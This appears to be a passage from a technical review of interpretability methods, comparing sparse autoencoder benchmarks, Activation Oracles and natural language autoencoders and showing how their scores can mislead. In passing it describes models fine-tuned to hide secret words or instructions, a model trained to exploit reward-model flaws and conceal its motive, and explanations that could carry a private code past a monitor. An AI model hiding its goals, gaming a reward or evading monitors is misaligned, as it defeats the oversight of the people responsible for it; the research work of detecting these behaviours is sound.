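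Other scores can fail on the same data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on this data and tested whether probes restricted to 16 entries could detect individual true features. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although the average cosine similarity between entries and their matched true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common benchmark score, which measures how well removing entries corrects a biased probe, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, reconstruction error distinguished autoencoders more clearly and consistently than any other score in the study, but it does not measure feature recovery.

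Labelled concepts can partly replace true features when those are unavailable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders on image data with an untrained one and with random activations. Only the scores that match entries to labelled concepts, and one called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both controls.

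### Random dictionaries

Researchers can measure how much dictionary size contributes to reconstruction of real activations by preventing the dictionary from learning. Korznikov and colleagues gave each autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B a dictionary of 73,728 random entries, with about 160 active at a time. In one version, the entries stayed fixed and only the encoder learned. In others, each entry could change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay above a limit. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12.

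| Dictionary entries | FVE | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Similarity at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Similarity at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Similarity at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses the single most relevant entry, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing copies entries from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

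Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The scores for judged explanations support this: the version limited to 0.80 scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Probing scores also depend surprisingly little on training. Among tens of thousands of dictionary entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a large dictionary raises the probing score even without training.

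"Match" is too strong a word for the reconstruction results. Fixed random entries leave 57% of the variance unexplained and the version limited to 0.80 leaves 21%, compared with 15% for trained entries. Across two language models, fully trained autoencoders scored significantly higher on FVE in all 30 comparisons, but in only 21 on probing and 20 on causal editing. Fixed random entries score 0.562 on causal editing, which is not far above the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing and so preserves every other fact.

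The entries in the 0.80 version are also less random than the name "soft-frozen" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an entry has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.80 with a given true feature. But a vector with a similarity of 0.80 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.60 to almost any other direction (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. An entry that has moved this far can respond strongly to a feature it has learned, so this version's good results do not show that learning has no effect on the scores. The fixed random dictionary is a better control, and its FVE of 0.43 more closely estimates what a dictionary of this size achieves before its entries have learned anything.

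## Can a knowledgeable decoder answer without reading the activation?

Researchers can give an activation to a language model, called the decoder, which answers questions about it in words, instead of splitting the activation into features and explaining each one. The network that produced the activation is called the *target model*. A decoder is far more flexible than a probe, and it has a great deal of world knowledge before it receives any activation.

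A transformer handles tokens as vectors, so researchers can put a placeholder token in the decoder's prompt and insert the target's activation at that position. *Patchscopes*, an early version of this method, uses a decoder with no additional training, often a copy of the target, and a prompt such as "The name of the city is". *LatentQA* trains the decoder on questions and answers about activations.

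### How an Activation Oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to many kinds of question. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h:

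h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers enter at the same strength.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts the tokens that come before or after the activations it receives.
- Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The remaining 64,000 are questions about the target's system prompt, the instructions that set its role. One asks what tone the assistant uses.

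The researchers then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to have hidden knowledge or behaviour, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of the language model Gemma gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, a Llama model follows encoded instructions and keeps them secret. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. It also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying which gender a model had learned to assume for its user.

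The fourth test was to find out what subject a model had been fine-tuned to give bad advice about. The oracle and the earlier method both scored about 2 out of 5, which is the score for identifying the subject. The oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model, on three of the four tests. Prompting worked better on the encoded instructions.

Anthropic, which had researchers on the project, warns that oracles "might be too expressive". Suppose a model's activations encode several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from could infer this from those facts, and the inference would be wrongly attributed to the model.

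### Text inversion and prior knowledge

A decoder can answer correctly in two ways that reveal little about the target. It can recover the text around the activation and answer from that, which is called *text inversion*, or it can answer from prior knowledge. The two often combine, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. Activation Oracles are heavily trained to recover text, since the task in 60% of their training examples is to identify nearby tokens.

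Recovering text can also be a useful goal. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) train a decoder to generate inputs that produce activations similar to a given one, then use what those inputs have in common to infer what the activation encodes. Inversion is a problem when researchers take the decoder's answer as evidence of what the target knows or has worked out.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems. The researchers started with six tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The decoder and the target were the same model. For comparison, they gave the original model the input text and the question, with no activation. The table shows average accuracy.

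| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, neither Patchscopes nor the LatentQA decoder beats the text alone, even though Patchscopes produces many outputs per question and counts as correct if any contains the answer. The LatentQA decoder does significantly better than text alone on some tasks. On Llama, for example, it identifies athletes' sports correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for text alone.

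This comparison shows that the tasks don't require access to the target's activations, but it doesn't show that the decoder ignores them. A copy of the target that reads the same text computes the same activations, so it should do well even on questions that depend on the target's internal state.

Li and colleagues then tested text inversion directly by training one model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of a single layer, and giving the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. This method averaged 0.64 accuracy, the same as the LatentQA decoder. They state that inversion always does better when the decoder also uses only that layer, but in their own results the LatentQA decoder is more accurate on both athlete tasks (0.68 against 0.58 for position, and 0.83 against 0.76 for sport). Inversion can therefore account for most of the decoder's success,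 but perhaps not all.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns this two-step procedure into a method. One model rebuilds the text and another answers from it, so a researcher can at least see which text the answer came from.

In the cross-model test, a Ministral decoder received activations from Llama. The LatentQA decoder's average accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.08, even after training on Llama's activations. Ministral answers 68% of these questions correctly from text, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the drop. The decoder apparently could not recover the subject of the question from another model's activations. A decoder from a different family would be a good way to separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, but only once it can read the target's activations.

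### Who knows the facts?

Li and colleagues' strongest test uses invented people. In their PersonaQA dataset, each person has a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people, then gave the decoder the model's activations on text that mentions them.

In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotypes the names suggest. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on them, accuracy fell to 3%. The answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so the decoder was mostly guessing from the names.

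In a third version, both the people and the attributes are made up, so a decoder cannot guess them. This made it possible to vary which model had learned the facts. The table averages accuracy over the six attributes.

| Which model learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and decoder | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Decoder only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A decoder that knows the facts does just as well when the target has never learned them, so all the accuracy in the last row must come from the decoder. Some of that accuracy probably comes from guessing, since the dataset in the last two rows has at most ten possible values per attribute.

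The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. In the dataset with fewer values, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, while random guessing would get at least 0.10. The activations may therefore contain little information about these people, so even a perfect decoder might have scored poorly.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they could not recall the answers, but they may be better than an untrained decoder at guessing common foods and sports. A closer control would test the same oracle on activations from a model that had not learned the biographies.

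The Taboo result is better evidence, because the secret word is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same distribution of answers for all 20 models. If the 20 words are all different and the oracle names one word each time, it would be right at most 5% of the time on average, well below the measured 21%.

That argument applies only to the average over all the words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for secret words with a related decoder, counted how often each word came up for models whose secret was a different word. For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of these cases. A high score on the model whose secret is "book" is therefore weak evidence that the decoder read the activation.

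### Vague answers and better training

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pushed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. On three tasks designed to rule out text inversion, the oracles scored at or near chance:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the target wrote it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the sum was.
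- The target had changed its answer to please the user, and its written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
- The target was working on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. The oracle could not identify what was confusing it.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model abandons a line of reasoning, but their correct answers mostly repeated keywords from nearby text. On topics censored in China, they answered mostly from their own knowledge. They had more success in settings closer to their training. For example, when researchers slightly altered the target's activations, the oracles could detect the change before it showed in the target's text.

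One of the near-chance results may come from how the researchers scored the answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task about pleasing the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 when they ranked examples by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". The oracle was using information that the accuracy score did not reflect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies a different problem, in which a fine-tuned oracle fails to name particular concepts that are present in the activation.

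Bauer and colleagues blame part of the vagueness on the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions ask for details of a prompt that may be hard to retrieve from the activations, which rewards guessing. For better questions, they had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text the target had written itself, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and inserted them at greater strength.

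They evaluated these changes on AObench, a set of 11 tests designed to limit the benefit of text inversion. One test uses identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. In another, the oracle has to predict what answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal. They value the new oracles more for being specific and following instructions.

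Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that on secret-word tasks an oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether to trust its answer. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative. In Bauer and colleagues' version of Taboo, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time in the one-fifth of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Agreement does not rule out that an answer came from prior knowledge, since a decoder that favours one guess will also give it repeatedly.

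### Does the decoder add anything to the text?

Someone investigating a model's behaviour can usually read the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Would this change your answer?* whether a decoder helps such a reader predict what the model will do. Their system, CHIVE, finds surprising behaviour in real conversations and runs experiments to discover what causes it.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function that returns a random whole number. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names were causing the mistake.

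Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. A language model, called the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also consult one of three tools: an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder (whose decoder learns by reconstruction), or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

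| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini. More tool calls and more token positions made no difference for Opus.

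The tools' outputs did contain relevant information. A judge checked the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for hints that the edited part of the prompt mattered, and found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The hints alone predicted which claims were true with an AUC of 0.60. Adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, so the predictor could already have got nearly all of this information from the conversation. If the researchers had tested only the hints, they might have concluded that the tool worked.

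The tools could also mislead the predictor. Gemma once filled in the streaming channel name "xqc", copied from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The descriptions at those tokens mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect.

CHIVE favours reading the text because every cause it tests is in the prompt. In Taboo, the secret is only in the model's weights, and reading the conversation does not reveal it directly. Together, the two results suggest that decoders are most useful when the text lacks the answer. The highest achievable score on CHIVE is also unknown, since some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

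Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied a similar baseline to four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A good hypothesis from a decoder is therefore weak evidence that the decoder was needed to find it.

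### Brain scans and leaking explanations

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. Recent methods translate brain activity into features and pass these to an image generator trained on huge numbers of pictures. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found that two such methods worked well on a popular dataset whose training and test images overlap in content. On a dataset designed to avoid this overlap, the results were much worse, and the methods turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic but wrong pictures. An older method with a less powerful generator gave faithful results on both datasets. When the researchers shuffled the brain data so that it contained no information about the images, they still got convincing pictures from one method by generating five and keeping the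 one closest to the target, a selection step taken from the method's original study. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends also testing whether the generator can reproduce an image from its true features, because if it can't, even perfect brain data would not be enough.

An explanation can also help its reader simply by giving away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, score a model's explanations by whether they help a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers. The simulator may succeed from the question alone, so they subtract its accuracy without the explanation. To control for leaked answers, they split the examples by whether the simulator can get the answer from the explanation alone, and average the gains in the two groups with equal weight. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 30 points on 90 examples where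 they leak the answer, and lower it by 10 points on 10 examples where they don't. The plain average gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10. When leaks are common, the adjusted score depends heavily on a few examples. On one dataset, about 97% of human explanations leaked the answer, so half the score depended on the other 3%.

### The same decoder without the activation

All these cases call for the same baseline, which is to run the decoder again without the activation or explanation and subtract that score. It plays the same role as the explanation-free rules for judged explanations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making it a standard check. What replaces the activation determines what the baseline measures:

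- With only the question, the decoder's score shows how far prior knowledge and guessing can go.
- With the original text in place of the activation, the score also includes everything the decoder can work out from the text.
- With an activation or explanation from a different input, the decoder gets the usual kind of input but the wrong content. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compare matched and mismatched explanations in this way.

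As with Chen's small scorer, removing the input only at test time can make the baseline too weak. A fairer baseline is a second copy of the decoder trained on the same questions, with text in place of activations.

Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-only copy performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider the run reliable enough to be strong evidence. They argue that even if the result held on every task, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help audit a different model. For monitoring a model whose text is available, it would be no more useful than a decoder that reads the text.

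## Does better reconstruction from text mean a truer explanation?

Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers, so researchers can train them only on properties they already know how to label. A natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description, needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

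### How the training works

The researchers choose one layer of a frozen target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Let h be an activation from that layer, scaled to length 1.

1. The *verbalizer* is a complete copy of the target model. Like an Activation Oracle, it receives the activation at a placeholder token, but here h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the token's embedding. It then writes a few short paragraphs, z, describing h.
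2. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target model that stops at the chosen layer. It reads z inside another fixed prompt. An affine map, which multiplies by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, turns the activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.
3. The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations and sampled descriptions.

The verbalizer and reconstructor do not train well if both start as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and writes down what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at each cut to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation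 from the summary. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target model. After the warm start, FVE (the fraction of variance explained, as for sparse autoencoders) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage does not require summaries. The reconstructor still learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is a sample of discrete words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average error more likely. If four descriptions have errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.36 and 0.28, the average is 0.30, so the second and fourth become more likely and the third less likely. Both models update on the same batch, so the reconstructor, which acts as the grader, keeps adapting to the verbalizer it grades.

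The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE rose. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the warm-started verbalizer discourages this drift. The autoencoders reach a final FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use the explanations to recover facts about the text or predict the model's behaviour. Scores on all five tests rose with FVE for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as Opus's rise from 83% to 86% on classification. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare autoencoders but don't show that one is needed. Opus had the lowest FVE of the three models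 but the best score on four of the tests, so FVE is a poor guide to how useful explanations are when the target models differ.

They also tested whether an explanation is related to what the model does next. When Opus completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and it produced the new rhyme about half the time.

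The best evidence that natural language autoencoders are useful in practice comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

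But the verbalizer in this game was a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded information from the documents describing the flaws. An answer could come from those weights rather than from the activation, as with the decoders that had learned facts about invented people. That matters little to an auditor who wants to know the secret, but it weakens the result as evidence that the explanations describe the activations.

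*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* has better evidence that a verbalizer responds to the vector it receives. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers add the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtract the one for "man". Across four open models and many analogies, the resulting vector's explanation named the fourth word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. No text had produced this vector, so the verbalizer could not have recovered a source text. It might still have completed some analogies using what it learned in training, for instance by working out a capital from a country.

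In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) repeated several tests during the training of autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique might solve a maths problem. They still got better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces useful information with information that helps reconstruction more.

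That other information could be the original text itself. In the same study, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This baseline corresponds to an explanation-free rule for judges. An autoencoder that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. The baseline result is for one model and may not carry over to Claude, but a reconstructor can evidently score in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report without any interpretation of the activation.

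But the explanations contain more than quotations from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given the explanations than when given the text. The explanations therefore contained true information that Qwen did not report when given the text. The verbalizer is also a version of Qwen, and may have inferred some of this information while writing the explanations.

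### Starting from false descriptions

Explanations that carry useful information can still contain many false claims. Given a passage about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, a verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such confabulation was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The warm start can be used to test whether reconstruction favours true descriptions. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure, changing only Claude's summaries. Claude wrote one set normally, but for the other it had to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then rated each claim's plausibility, meaning how well it fitted the text.

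| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two autoencoders differ by only 0.02 in FVE, but the normal one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the false-start explanations slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible. If true descriptions were the only good way to get an accurate reconstruction, the false-start autoencoder should have ended with either a poor FVE or mostly true claims.

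Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer copied it after the warm start but dropped it completely within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about the activation and takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help reconstruction. If a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for texts about dogs and "dog" for texts about cats, a reconstructor could learn the swap and be just as accurate.

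Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly in the false descriptions, even when told to make everything false, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. Another autoencoder, whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false-start autoencoder may therefore have relied mainly on a few correct words. Either way, a reader could not tell from its FVE that nearly everything else in its explanations is wrong.

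These experiments used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE (0.61) than either Qwen autoencoder, but its claims are much more reliable. About 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details were judged plausible. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Qwen because the judges and texts differ, but the gap is large.

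### Confabulation and usefulness can rise together

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They measured confabulation by having one judge compare each claim with the source text, and usefulness by having another answer questions using only the explanation.

They combine two measures into a confabulation index. R is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start:

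index = ½(R/R₀ + D/D₀).

Over training, the index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Much of the increase in the index also came from writing defects, which roughly doubled in number, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%. Better reconstruction did not reduce false claims on any of the three models, which agrees with the flat rate for Claude.

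To measure usefulness, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" when the question is who lent the book. Without an explanation, a reader does no better than chance. During training, the typical probability that the reader gave to the right answer rose from about 60–67% to 68–82% with the correct explanation, and fell from about 22–32% to 8–20% with the other text's explanation. So the explanations increasingly distinguished the two texts, mostly because the wrong explanation became more misleading.

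An explanation can therefore be useful even when the source text doesn't support most of its claims. With explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, readers picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, yet the source text did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. A few correct details are enough to pick the right continuation, but the percentage of unsupported claims covers everything the verbalizer wrote.

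### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also show that the training objective does not reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be one of four vectors: right (1,0), left (−1,0), up (0,1) or down (0,−1). If the explanation correctly describes the vector as horizontal, it rules out two of them and so provides one bit of information.

The reconstructor has to output a single vector u of length 1. Its squared error is

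‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u.

If h is equally likely to be right or left, h·u averages to zero for every u, so the expected error is 2. All four vectors also average to zero, so the expected error is 2 without any explanation too, and the true statement does not improve the verbalizer's score.

Now suppose a true explanation narrows the vector to right or up. This also rules out two possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is (½,½), so the best output points along the diagonal and the expected error falls to 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59. Both statements are true and provide one bit each, but only the second is rewarded. In general, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that remain possible, so information that doesn't change μ has no effect. This is also why the statement "the bits differ" was useless to the decoder in the exclusive-or example.

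Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. Suppose the true vector points right, (1,0), the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). Without the explanation, right has a probability of about 51% and up about 44%. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of all four vectors, about (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. If the explanation rules out the vertical vectors, the probability of right rises to about 96%, the estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01, so the explanation now earns a reward. The expected reward, summed over many noise levels, is about one bit, which is the amount of information the explanation provides.

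The table compares the two methods. "Properties" is the reader's accuracy at identifying features of the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Model | Training | Properties | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
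| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA keeps the explanations about as useful and makes them better written, but most claims are still unsupported. The four-vector example shows that the standard reward misses some true information, but this does not explain the improvement, because confabulation arises when a reward credits false text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can also reward unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can attribute to the new objective.

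Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. After the usual training, they ran 50 more rounds in which a judge compared each explanation with the text and with possible continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that injected concepts appeared in the explanations less often. When they instead used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. The normal autoencoder described a notice about a Korean language programme as a presentation by a named university's student organisation, and got the university wrong. The autoencoder trained with the reward throughout described it as an academic event "likely" in a university setting.

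Lek and colleagues warn that checking explanations against the text may also pull them towards the text and away from what can be read only in the activation. In addition, the judge gives no credit for true statements about the model's own reasoning, because it cannot check them.

### Is identifying an activation the same as describing it?

A researcher had independently arrived at much the same design, using Qwen3-8B and a different warm start based on answering questions and predicting nearby words. One test turned each of 1,000 activations into a description and back into a vector, then looked for the closest original activation. The closest was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

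The same descriptions left out a lot of information that the activations contained. The table compares a linear probe on the activation to GPT-5 answering from the description.

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

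Training on multilingual text raised the last figure to 78.5%, still far below the probe. We should expect some gap, because the probes had labelled examples of each property, while the descriptions had to serve every question at once. But the two results together show that retrieval requires little information. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which a topic and a few nearby words can supply. The descriptions also changed details freely. One changed a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob into one where Sarah gives away marbles.

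*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) turns this into a general objection. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" and "unfortunately" to find the right region of activation space. The claim about the decision could then be missing or false without affecting the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

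They contrast this with an intervention from earlier research on Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and proposed that it first represents Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The proposal predicted this result, and the test could have proved it wrong. By contrast, a reconstructor that recovers only Texas gives "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" the same score, even though only the first hints at how the model reached Texas.

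The argument is correct about what a good reconstruction guarantees, but Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to what a description says about an activation's role. For example, some activations at "unfortunately" might occur when the model is about to soften bad news and others when it is copying a quotation. If these activations differ, stating which case applies reduces the error, and training rewards it. A claim about the model's reasoning can therefore earn a reward when it helps tell activations apart. The reward would be the same if the verbalizer consistently swapped the two statements and the reconstructor had learned the swap, which is one way a private code could arise.

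Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test passes two explanations through the reconstructor and selects the one whose reconstruction is closer to the real activation. The original explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat near-copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), so this second result could be chance.

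The score penalised a true paraphrase far more than a false detail. Making one claim false moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the real activation on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further. Using another conversation's explanation moved it 23.86 degrees further.

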